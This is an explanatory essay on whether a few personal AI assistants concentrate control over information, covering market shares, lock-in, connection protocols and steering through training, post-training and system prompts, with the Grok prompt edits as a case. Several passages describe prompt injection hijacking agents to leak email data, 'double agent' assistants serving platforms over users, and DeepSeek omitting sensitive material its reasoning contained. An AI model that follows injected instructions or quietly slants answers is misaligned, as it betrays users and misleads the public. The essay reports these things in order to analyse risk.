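# Do widely used personal AI assistants concentrate control over information, and could that lead to catastrophe?

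## What are personal AI assistants, and what is the worry about them?

A personal AI assistant is software built on a large AI model that one person uses regularly for information, advice and tasks. It may remember that person between conversations. Well-known examples are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic). Some assistants, known as agents, can also buy things, make bookings or send messages through the user's accounts. Siri and Alexa are over a decade old, but as Shivam explains in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, traditional voice assistants mostly relied on predefined commands, while an agent takes a goal and works out the steps.

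The big companies released several such agents in 2026. In May, Google announced Gemini Spark, which it described as a shift from answering questions to doing work for the user (*The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*). OpenAI followed in September with an agent that can schedule meetings and arrange travel (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Anthropic introduced Claude Duet in October, which Shao (2026) described as a bid for a place in users' daily routines (*Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*).

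The worry is that if most people come to learn about the world and get things done through a handful of assistants, whoever controls those assistants could change what whole populations believe and do, perhaps permanently. A related worry is that, even if nobody misuses the assistants, these few systems could fail when everyone depends on them.

### Choosing a doctor, four ways

Suppose someone has just moved to a new city and needs a doctor.

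Someone looking for a doctor or dentist with a search engine types a few words and gets a ranked page of links. The company behind the engine sets the order, and people tend to start at the top. The user still does most of the work. They pick which pages to open, decide how much a bad review matters, weigh a short wait against a long bus ride, and phone the practice. An opinion piece on the internet-policy site CircleID similarly describes search as a process in which people compared sources, noticed where they disagreed and formed their own view.

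A chatbot gives someone looking for a doctor a short answer, with perhaps three names and a reason for each. It has gone through the web pages and dropped most of them. Unless the user said what they wanted, it has also decided what makes a doctor a good choice. The user can still doubt the answer and still makes the decision. The main loss is that they can't see the alternatives, because the answer doesn't show which doctors were left out. According to EMARKETER's *Gemini brings agentic healthcare booking to users with Zocdoc integration*, 28% of consumers who use AI for health information already use it to look for places to get care.

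An agent can also make the booking. In August 2026 the US booking service Zocdoc connected its directory to the Gemini app, so that adults in the US can describe what they need, compare open appointments and book one without leaving the chat. Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc Partners with Google Gemini for Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking*, puts the directory at over 200,000 providers. It includes only those who list themselves on Zocdoc, which tells practices that its standard booking fees apply when a patient finds them through Gemini. So Google's choice of partner and each doctor's decision to list limit the user's options before the search begins. The service may well be better than booking by phone. Pennic gives a typical wait of 24 to 72 hours, against a US average of more than 31 days, although a directory of doctors with open slots will almost automatically have shorter waits than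 the average.

Gemini Spark takes over still more. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, the agent can draw on connected apps, past chats, the user's location and websites where the user has signed in. It chooses which sites to use for a task and may give them personal details. Google has designed it to ask for confirmation before it submits a web form, makes a purchase or sends a message, but the user can approve or reject only the option shown. Someone who approves a doctor's appointment for Tuesday at nine has not seen the other doctors the agent ruled out. Users can also schedule tasks, and Google warns that they may not be able to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

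A spatial assistant sits in glasses, earbuds or a similar device, senses the user's surroundings, and can add speech or visuals to them. For example, it might pick up a cough on the walk to work and suggest a nearby clinic without being asked. The software then chooses when to raise the subject as well as what to suggest. Ordinary agents have begun to do some of this using mail and calendars. OpenAI's Dot can suggest on its own how it might help, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026).

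### How an assistant is built

A personal AI assistant is built on a model, a very large statistical system that a company trains to predict the next word in text, mostly from the internet. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of predicting whether "door" or "chair" is more likely to follow "Someone opened the". After enough training, the model can write fluently about a topic such as doctors, but it might continue a forum rant about them as readily as answer a question.

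In post-training, the company trains the model further, for instance on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers. This sets the assistant's tone, what it refuses to do and its leanings. It also largely determines whether the assistant suggests a diagnosis or tells people to see a doctor.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's first message. Users generally don't see it. By adding one line to it, the operator could make the model offer a particular booking service to every user who asks about doctors, without retraining the model.

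The model's training ended before this week, so the model has no information about this week's appointments. In a step called retrieval, the software searches the web or a database and gives the model the results along with the question. If the search misses a clinic's page, the answer is unlikely to include that clinic.

Memory gives an assistant more information about its user. Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* describes an assistant that links past conversations with the user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. If someone once mentioned a fear of needles, such an assistant might list different doctors for them than for their neighbour. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warned in *AI agents*, an opinion of July 2026, that stored user histories also make it costly and difficult to switch to another agent.

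Connected accounts (mail, calendar, shops, booking services) let an agent take actions as well as answer questions. They also give outsiders a way to attack. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent may follow them when it reads the text as part of its task. In one of Google's examples, an agent takes private information from the user's emails and posts it on a public website.

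Different companies can run these parts. The Autorité points out that developers can build agents on other firms' models, and then depend on those firms technically and contractually. So a company other than the one named on the app may be able to change what the app tells people.

### Concentration, control and uniformity

People discussing AI assistants often conflate market concentration, control and uniformity. Market concentration is the share of use that goes to a few suppliers. Control is the ability to decide what an assistant says, leaves out or does for its users, regardless of who formally owns it. Uniformity is the degree to which different users get the same content.

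Either of these can happen without the other. A single supplier with the whole market could use its records of each person to send every patient in a city to a different clinic, or to tell every voter something different. Ten rival assistants that all draw on one booking directory would recommend much the same doctors. CircleID's piece cites a 2025 study of 27 language models on 155 topics, in which almost all the models gave less varied answers than a basic web search. If this second-hand report holds up, content can narrow across many models without anyone intending it.

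Market share doesn't measure control over information. A government that can order five companies to change their assistants has more control than any one of those companies. A company with most of the market may have less control than its share suggests if it can't make its model behave reliably.

A slant is easier to detect when the assistant gives everyone the same answer, because a single screenshot can expose it. If the slant differs from user to user, people have no matching answers to compare, and an investigator would have to query the assistant while posing as many different people. However, uniform answers make errors more dangerous, because everyone who asks gets the same mistake.

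The company that runs an assistant is the most obvious candidate to control it, and its motives may be ordinary commercial ones. The Autorité notes that advertising and partnerships may influence the responses users get, and Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, writes of "double agents", assistants that appear to serve the user while they work for the platform. An employee with access to the system prompt or training data might edit them without the company's approval. A government could pressure the company through contracts, licences or threats. An intruder could affect one user's assistant through prompt injection, or every user's by breaking into the operator's systems.

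The last candidate is the AI system itself. Gabriel and colleagues say they attribute no beliefs or desires to assistants, but they hold that assistants have enough autonomy to act in ways that fit neither the developer's expectations nor the user's. Goodman also doubts that even the most willing providers can fully control their agents.

### The argument in five steps

No single author states the argument in quite this form, but most versions need something like the following.

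1. **Most people rely on assistants.** Occasional use isn't enough. People have to turn to the assistant first and seldom check its answers elsewhere.
2. **Few suppliers provide them.** The Autorité credits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together with more than 84% of the market for AI agents. With a hundred suppliers of similar size, a would-be controller would have to capture a great many of them.
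3. **Someone can steer them.** The steering has to work reliably, at scale, and quietly enough that users don't leave.
4. **Steering changes beliefs and actions enough to matter.** A slanted answer may move nobody. Actions are a partly separate channel, because an agent that books the appointment doesn't have to persuade anyone that the doctor is good. It only needs a user who clicks "confirm".
5. **Nothing corrects it in time.** Rival products, journalists, courts, regulators and users who compare notes would all have to fail, or come too late.

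The argument fails if any of its five steps is false, but the steps also make each other more likely. The more people rely on assistants, the more time an assistant has to influence them, and the more likely they are to hear about any manipulation through the assistants carrying it out. Someone who thinks each step is unlikely on its own could therefore underestimate the chance that all five are true by simply multiplying the separate probabilities.

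Goodman describes a more hopeful possibility, which bears mostly on correction. Truly independent agents could check facts on a large scale for their users, find them better deals and help them avoid the interface tricks that websites use to push people into choices. Wide use of assistants would then weaken the big platforms. A lot depends on whether people can bring their own agent or have to use the one that comes with the platform.

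A variant of the argument keeps the heavy reliance on a small number of suppliers but replaces deliberate steering with a shared fault. The fault might be sudden, like an outage that leaves millions of people unable to book, pay or look things up on the same morning. It might also be an error that nobody notices because every assistant repeats it. Or each assistant might work as intended but cause trouble in combination with the others. In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, the blog post that introduced the longer report, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) imagine thousands of assistants trying to book the same service at once and crashing it. This variant requires less proof, since it assumes no motive or secrecy. But an outage is easy to notice, and people usually start repairing what they can see is broken.

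### Where the worry came from

Two forum essays set out early versions of this worry before the products existed. One was *Persuasion Tools* by Kokotajlo (2020), who himself expected only a modest decline in how well societies reason. In the other, *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) imagined an "assistant bot" that filters its user's news and becomes hard for the user to leave.

Gabriel and colleagues' report followed in April 2024, with more than fifty authors, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research. They defined an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. "Function" here means what the designers intend, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one.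 The double agent has no obvious place in this definition if its designers meant it to favour them over the user, because it is then working as intended rather than malfunctioning. The report did warn that personalisation and fluent conversation leave people open to inappropriate influence. Its six headline themes also include autonomy, effects on society and the lack of good tests, but not market concentration.

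Concentration entered the discussion largely through competition policy. The Autorité worries that agents are becoming gateways to digital services, and that whoever decides which offers appear in an answer can steer demand. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill in June 2026 that would require user agents, including the platforms' own, to serve their users faithfully. These worries are about shoppers, sellers and fair markets. They overlap with the catastrophic argument about how few suppliers there are and who can steer users' choices, but they don't extend to the end of civilisation.

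An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would also count, even if everyone survived it. A stolen election, a decade of censorship or a collapsed health system would not count, however terrible, as long as people could eventually recover. If all five steps hold, someone has the power to steer a population. Showing that the result would last forever or kill everyone requires a separate argument.

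## How concentrated are AI assistants, and will they stay that way?

OpenAI runs the most widely used AI assistant, ChatGPT. In December 2026 it reported 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people worldwide, and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Company announcements collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) give 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, so the total has grown about twelvefold in three years.

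Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta reported more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that these figures aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's, because OpenAI counts weekly users and its rivals count monthly users. Someone who opens an assistant once a month appears in every monthly count but only about a quarter of weekly counts.

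Google also has AI Mode, a tab in Google Search that answers questions like a chatbot, and AI Overviews, AI-written summaries placed above the search results. People who use only these never open the Gemini app, so Google's app figure understates how many people get AI answers from Google. Many of them typed something into a search box and got an AI answer without having chosen an assistant.

Using an assistant is very different from relying on one. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots February 2026* (2026) reports that most people had still never used a chatbot app as of that month. But in a survey reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), 62% of American consumers expected to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years. Karen Webster, who runs PYMNTS, thinks this mostly reflects a wish to browse faster. She compares letting an agent choose and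 pay to handing your house and office keys to a valet you have never met.

Few people could currently give a personal agent that access, even if they wanted to. OpenAI offers its personal agents, called dots, only on paid plans, so at most about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users could have one.

### What the 84% measures

The figure of 84% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together comes from the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), the full text of the French opinion on AI agents. The authority took it from a French news site, which got it from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app and website use. The figure is worldwide, for May 2026. For France, the opinion gives only visitor numbers. ChatGPT had 21.6 million visitors in September 2025, more than any other assistant.

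EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* breaks the figure down into 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude in May 2026, a total of 84.4%. These are shares of users across mobile apps and the web, so the 84% mostly describes people asking a chatbot questions, although the opinion is about agents. Someone who asked one question in May also counts as much as someone who used the assistant all day.

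Assistant use is similarly concentrated when measured by time spent, but the top three are different. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Claude is probably not in this top three because so many of its users are on the web, and app time excludes web use.

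The estimates are also less precise than they look. Google's chief executive said in May 2026 that Gemini had passed 900 million monthly users, but Sensor Tower's estimate for the same month was about 662 million, according to Digital Applied (2026). Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 1.1 billion, so ChatGPT was either far ahead of Gemini or only a little ahead, depending on which Gemini figure is right.

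However, ChatGPT's share has clearly been falling. Digital Applied reports Sensor Tower figures of 65.3% in December 2024, 52.8% in December 2025 and 46.4% in May 2026. ChatGPT gained users very quickly throughout this period, but its rivals gained them faster.

### The Herfindahl index

Economists often summarise market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones, which makes sense if the concern is the power of the biggest firms.

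If all we knew was that three firms held 84%, we could still work out a minimum. The index is lowest when the three are equal, at 28% each, and then they contribute

3 × 28² = 2,352.

Any unevenness raises this. If one firm gains *d* points from another, their two squares become (28 + *d*)² + (28 − *d*)², which is 2*d*² more than before. Sensor Tower's actual shares are quite uneven:

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026.

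If no other supplier is bigger than Anthropic, the remaining 15.6% adds at most 134 to the index, so the index for May 2026 was between 3,026 and 3,160.

Under the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The previous edition, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500. The index for AI assistants is above both thresholds, but it has fallen. In December 2024, ChatGPT's 65.3% share alone contributed 65.3² = 4,264 points, so the total has dropped by at least 1,100 points in 17 months.

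I would be a mistake to read too much into the exact number, because the index assumes that each customer belongs to one supplier.

That assumption doesn't hold for people who use two assistants. Suppose a town has two assistants. If half the residents use only one and half use only the other, each assistant has 50% of the use and the index is 5,000. If everyone uses both equally, the shares and the index are the same, but everyone can compare two answers, which makes a slant easier to notice, and each company can reach the whole town instead of half of it.

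Apptopia found that about 20% of AI users used at least two apps in February 2026. The other 80% or so used only one, so competition between assistants may make little difference to what they see on most days. The overlap also means that ChatGPT reaches a larger fraction of users than its 46.4% share suggests. Dividing ChatGPT's 1.1 billion users by 46.4%, or Gemini's 662 million by 27.7%, gives a total of about 2.4 billion, so Sensor Tower seems to be adding up the users of every service and counting people with two assistants twice. If the average person uses 1.2 assistants, ChatGPT reaches about 56% of everyone who uses one. This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' data.

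Counting apps can also understate concentration, because different apps may use the same company's models. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that Perplexity, a rival assistant, includes Anthropic's models, and that Apple's Siri includes ChatGPT. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Siri for a second opinion may therefore get another answer from OpenAI's model.

### What could concentrate the market further

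By autumn 2026 six big companies were offering personal agents. Von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, lists Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet, SpaceX's Grok Bot, Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot. Most of these companies added the agent to a product that people already opened every day.

A default assistant is the one that a phone, browser or app opens unless the user chooses another. Defaults matter because most people don't look for an alternative to something that already works, and a start-up has to persuade each user to install one. Google has put Gemini into Search, Gmail, Docs, Android and Chrome. Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows, its Edge browser and its office software, and Meta has put Meta AI into Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. EMARKETER expects Apple's new Siri to run inside the camera, messaging and calendar apps on billions of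 devices.

For this reason the Autorité distinguishes between entering the market and growing in it. Entry is fairly cheap because a newcomer can rent a model. Reaching users is expensive, but companies with operating systems and messaging apps can do it almost for free. By Google's count, Gemini grew from 400 million to 900 million monthly users in the year to May 2026, and Android and Search very likely contributed.

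Still, OpenAI and Anthropic became large without an operating system or a social network, as the Autorité acknowledges. So far, bundling has made the market less concentrated, because it has mostly helped Google catch up with ChatGPT. It could make the market more concentrated once Google has caught up.

Customer lock-in makes it hard for people who already use one assistant to move to another, because they would lose memory, settings and connections. Chatbots have little lock-in, since a person can paste the same question into two of them and compare the answers. Agents are harder to leave, and dots are a good example of why.

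Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and keeps working when its user is away. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* describes one that found its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. When a dot looks for such work unprompted, it can read from connected apps but can't change anything in them. Users decide which apps it can reach and can write rules for which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden.

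OpenAI expanded what dots can do in December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. With its user's approval, a dot can now sign in to websites with a saved login. In the US it can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. The user approves every purchase, and neither the dot nor the shop sees the card number.

Someone leaving after a year would have to write all those rules again, reconnect every app and teach the new agent their habits, including some they may never have stated because the old agent inferred them. They also couldn't easily clean up what the old agent had stored. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that users can't delete individual memories from a dot and have to delete the whole dot to clear what it has retained.

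Using two agents is also harder than using two chatbots. If both have a payment card and instructions to keep the fridge full, they will both order groceries. So as people delegate more, they may become less likely to use several assistants, a habit the Autorité counts as a limit on lock-in. The Autorité adds that moving data from one agent to another is technically difficult, even with the transfer tools that some companies provide.

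The marketplaces through which agents connect to other services could also increase concentration. At launch in September, dots could link to more than 4,000 apps. By December, OpenAI was advertising more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail, OpenTable and Instacart, though the two counts may not cover quite the same things. A restaurant-booking service will usually connect first to the agent with the most users, which makes that agent more useful and brings it more users. Economists call this a network effect. It can tip a market, meaning that a modest lead grows until one or two suppliers have nearly the whole market.

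How strongly this works depends on the technical rules for connecting shops to agents. The French opinion compares two sets of rules. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched in September 2025, a shop applies to take part, sends its catalogue in regular data feeds and sets up software for orders and payment. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google launched in January 2026 with partners such as Shopify, Walmart and Visa, a shop puts a file on its own website that lists what it offers and how customers can pay. In principle, any agent could read that file. If most shops publish one, a new agent can sell their goods from its first day, and the leader's advantage shrinks. If each big agent keeps its own application process, most shops will probably apply to only two or three.

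The code for both protocols is public, but that doesn't determine who decides on the next version. The Autorité worries that one company could govern the standard for everyone.

Developers have their own marketplaces, the cloud services where they rent models. Google, Amazon and Microsoft run the large ones and also make assistants, so a small company building an agent may rent its model, and the computers to run it on, from a competitor.

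Those computers are the other large cost. Every answer takes computing power, and agents need much more than chatbots because they work in many steps. The French opinion cites research in which agent tasks used up to 1,000 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary task. It also cites an estimate from the consultancy EY that one answer cost about 4 cents in 2023, while a complex task organised by an agent costs $1.20 on average in 2026. At that price, a newcomer with a million users who each set one such task a day would spend $1.2 million daily, or nearly $440 million a year, on computing alone. Most users of assistants pay nothing, so the company has to cover the cost until they do. Google can cover it with money from its other businesses, and OpenAI is a partner in a project to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

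### What pulls the other way

Models have become harder to tell apart, and for many everyday tasks a user wouldn't notice if a different company's model wrote the answer. An assistant built on a rented model can switch to a cheaper one, and prices range from a few cents to tens of dollars per million tokens. The Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC) reached a similar view in a draft report open for comment until 11 November 2026. According to a summary by the Greek trade site Infocom, companies still compete actively to develop models, while infrastructure and distribution are becoming concentrated among a few companies.

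Users also sometimes leave. The American Bazaar reports that ChatGPT uninstalls surged after OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Perplexity stopped testing ads in early 2026 because it feared losing users' trust, and Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of ads. Companies would have less reason to make these choices if they thought users couldn't go elsewhere.

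Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. These models tend to lag behind the best closed ones by some months, which matters for advanced research or programming but hardly at all for everyday tasks like booking a dentist appointment. The developer can't change or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded, so open-weight models matter more to the question of control than their market share suggests. But few people have the computers or the skill to run a large model at home. Most would use one through a company that runs it for them, and that company could change what the assistant tells them.

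OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, separates the agent from the model. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes a program called the Gateway, which runs on the user's own device. It stores the agent's memory and the user's preferences in files the user can read and edit, and it manages the connections to mail, calendar and other services. When the user asks for a restaurant booking, the Gateway looks up free evenings and dietary needs and sends them to a model with the request. The user can switch models with a one-line command, and the memory and connections stay in place.

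This removes much of the lock-in described above. It also lets people split their requests among several companies so that none sees everything, or keep medical questions on a model that runs at home. Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI have launched similar products, and the chipmaker Nvidia has built one on OpenClaw.

OpenClaw's main drawback is security. Attackers have used malicious add-ons to steal users' data and prompt injection to take over the agent. A large company handles such problems for everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini, while OpenClaw's users have to do much of that work themselves.

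that many people want the job.

Agents also depend on access to the platforms where they act. A shop or bank can block an outside agent's software or never connect to it. Meta, for example, blocked rival assistants from WhatsApp in favour of its own. The Italian competition authority and the European Commission both intervened, and ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in July 2026, according to Clubic. FitzGerald points out that a platform that never opens to outside agents also shuts them out, but without attracting a regulator's attention.

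Shops have their own reasons to keep agents out. When a sale goes through an agent, the shop no longer sees what the customer looked at or hesitated over, and the Autorité de la concurrence warns that this may make the shop's service worse. Some shops also have their own assistants to protect. According to Sensor Tower, Amazon shoppers who use the company's assistant, Rufus, buy at nearly twice the rate of those who don't, though people who ask about a product may already be closer to buying it. Banks also worry about third-party software moving their customers' money.

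Refusals like these stop any single agent from becoming the gateway to everything, but they probably hurt small agents more than large ones. OpenAI can negotiate a wallet agreement with Visa and Chase, while the developer of a free agent can't. Refusing a large agent may also get harder with time. Shopping sites in France get less than 5% of their traffic from agents today, and a shop can do without that. Few shops could turn away a quarter of their visitors, and the Autorité thinks agents' share of traffic could reach 20 to 25% by 2030.

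### Will the market tip?

Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. He accepts that the market for agents is still competitive, more so than search or social media, but he argues that this won't last. Models are becoming interchangeable, so their makers need another way to keep customers. An agent that has learned a person's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. The largest technology companies are also bundling agents with the platforms they own, restricting rivals' access to those platforms and buying possible challengers. He expects a monopoly or oligopoly, perhaps soon.

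Goodman, by contrast, hopes that independent agents will weaken the big platforms. Someone whose agent searches every shop has less reason to start at Amazon, and someone whose agent collects messages from every network can ignore the order in which Instagram displays them. FitzGerald thinks agents could work this way if people can take their data with them and the big platforms have to give outside agents access. He doesn't expect the platforms to allow this voluntarily.

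ChatGPT's falling share counts against a monopoly, at least for now. It counts less against von Thun's prediction of an oligopoly, because much of the lost share went to Google, which has the bundling advantages he describes. Anthropic's growth fits his account less well. But the share figures are from May 2026, before dots and Duet came out, and they mostly cover chatbots, which von Thun agrees are easy to leave. They are weak evidence about whether people will leave an agent that has had access to their accounts for two years.

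His argument also conflates two effects that lead to different outcomes. Lock-in retains existing customers, so by itself it would keep the market roughly as it is, with one large supplier, one medium-sized one and several small ones. For the market to tip, the leader has to become more attractive to people who haven't joined yet. New users gain little from an agent's memory of someone else's habits, but they gain a lot from ten thousand connected services or from finding the agent pre-installed on a new phone.

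So whether one company gains a monopoly depends more on the connection rules than on memory. If shops, banks and messaging apps connect to any agent on the same terms, several suppliers can survive even if their customers find it hard to switch. If connections depend on private deals, the companies with the most users will get the best terms. BEREC's draft allows that common protocols could make it easier to enter the market and to switch, but could also strengthen whoever controls the interface people use.

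On this evidence, a lasting oligopoly looks more likely than a monopoly or an open market with hundreds of agents. At least three of the companies have the money and users to keep competing, and Google, Meta and Microsoft each own platforms that the others can't easily take away. OpenClaw shows that a different design works, but it doesn't show that many people will choose it, and its creator, Steinberger, now works for OpenAI.

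Whether there is one supplier or four may matter less for control over information than it does for competition policy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which together account for 84% of use, are all American companies, so a single government has legal power over all three. If agents do lock people in, the market shares at the time most people first connect their accounts could last for many years. OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its $20 plan in December 2026.

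## Who can steer what an assistant says and does, and has anyone done so?

The small number of suppliers matters to the argument only if somebody can make their assistants favour certain answers or actions. Somebody could do this at at least seven points, from the text a model learns from to the final choice an agent makes. These points differ in who has access, how fast a change reaches users and how easily an outsider could notice it.

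### Training data

The developer chooses the training text, but anyone who publishes enough of it can influence the model. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* paper on China's state-coordinated media that identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset used to train models. Several versions of two American models, GPT and Claude, could also reproduce distinctive phrases from these media, at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. These rates show exposure more than influence, because a model that can complete a slogan won't necessarily defend the policy behind it.

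This route is slow and imprecise. A government that wanted to change what assistants say about Taiwan would have to publish for years, wait for companies to train new models on the text, and hope their filters didn't remove it. But it could reach the users of several rival assistants at once, because the companies collect much of the same public text. Outsiders can search for such material in an open dataset, but they have to guess from the model's answers if the dataset is closed.

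Training can also bias a model unintentionally. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refuse to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise the leaders of democracies. It attributes the difference to training data and safety mechanisms. American companies have no obvious reason to protect Xi in particular, so the bias looks unintended.

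### Post-training and the Chinese models

Post-training gives the developer much firmer control than editing a prompt, because its staff decide which answers to reward. Outsiders see only the answers the trained model gives. A new round of post-training takes longer than a prompt edit, but it affects everyone who uses the model, including customers of other companies that rent it.

China has written this kind of control into law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since 15 August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies have to register public services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can fine them or shut them down. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS).

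Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how Chinese models behave under this system. They collected 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that the government had censored on social media. They tested four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and others in 2025, asking each model the full set in 100 separate conversations.

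When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were wrong in ways a user might miss. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models, though the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no worse than those of the American models.

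Regulation seems the most likely explanation for the overall pattern of refusals, although Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish that it caused the censorship. Another possible explanation is that the Chinese models learned from Chinese text, from which decades of censorship have already removed a lot. Pan and Xu checked this by asking the same questions in English. The models refused less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. General weakness in the Chinese models doesn't explain the gap either, because the two groups were closer together on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was based on a version from before the rules took effect, but one early model is thin evidence about timing.

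At least some of the censorship is in the models themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carried over to models trained on its outputs. A filter on DeepSeek's servers couldn't explain that. So even a downloaded copy of an open-weight model may already be slanted.

Counting refusals can also miss most of the problem. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but its answers to politically sensitive questions often omitted or reframed material that appeared in its written reasoning.

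### Government pressure elsewhere

Models from other countries also withhold information. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official UN languages. They found some refusal or selective omission in models from every region, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. Governments didn't necessarily ask for this, since companies have their own reasons to avoid trouble at home.

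The US government has used its purchasing power to influence how models answer. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' answers. The order is far weaker than the Chinese rules because it covers federal purchases and doesn't prohibit any answer to the public. However, a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to train one model that meets the principles than to maintain two, and the order would then affect the answers all its users get.

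Outsiders also struggle to tell whether such a change removes a slant or adds one. According to Fortune, Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness, but any such test depends on someone's view of which answers are even-handed.

### The system prompt and Grok

One person with the right access can edit an assistant's system prompt in minutes, and the new instructions then apply to every user's next message. This happened at least twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the assistant Grok.

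In February 2025, users of X noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. Users could read the instruction because xAI had left the prompt open to them, and the company removed it after they pointed it out.

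In the early hours of 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and for several hours Grok made claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change violated its policies by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised further checks and published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, the latter confirmed by The Decoder (2025).

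xAI itself made the next change. In July, Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok's answers had moved to the right. In one answer, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, traced the shift to instructions that xAI had changed that Monday.

A system prompt gives fast but not very precise control. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok's answers often contradicted Musk's views on subjects such as immigration and transgender people, even though he wanted an alternative to what he saw as "woke" chatbots. The May change drew worldwide attention to Grok within hours, which whoever made it presumably didn't want.

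### Retrieved sources

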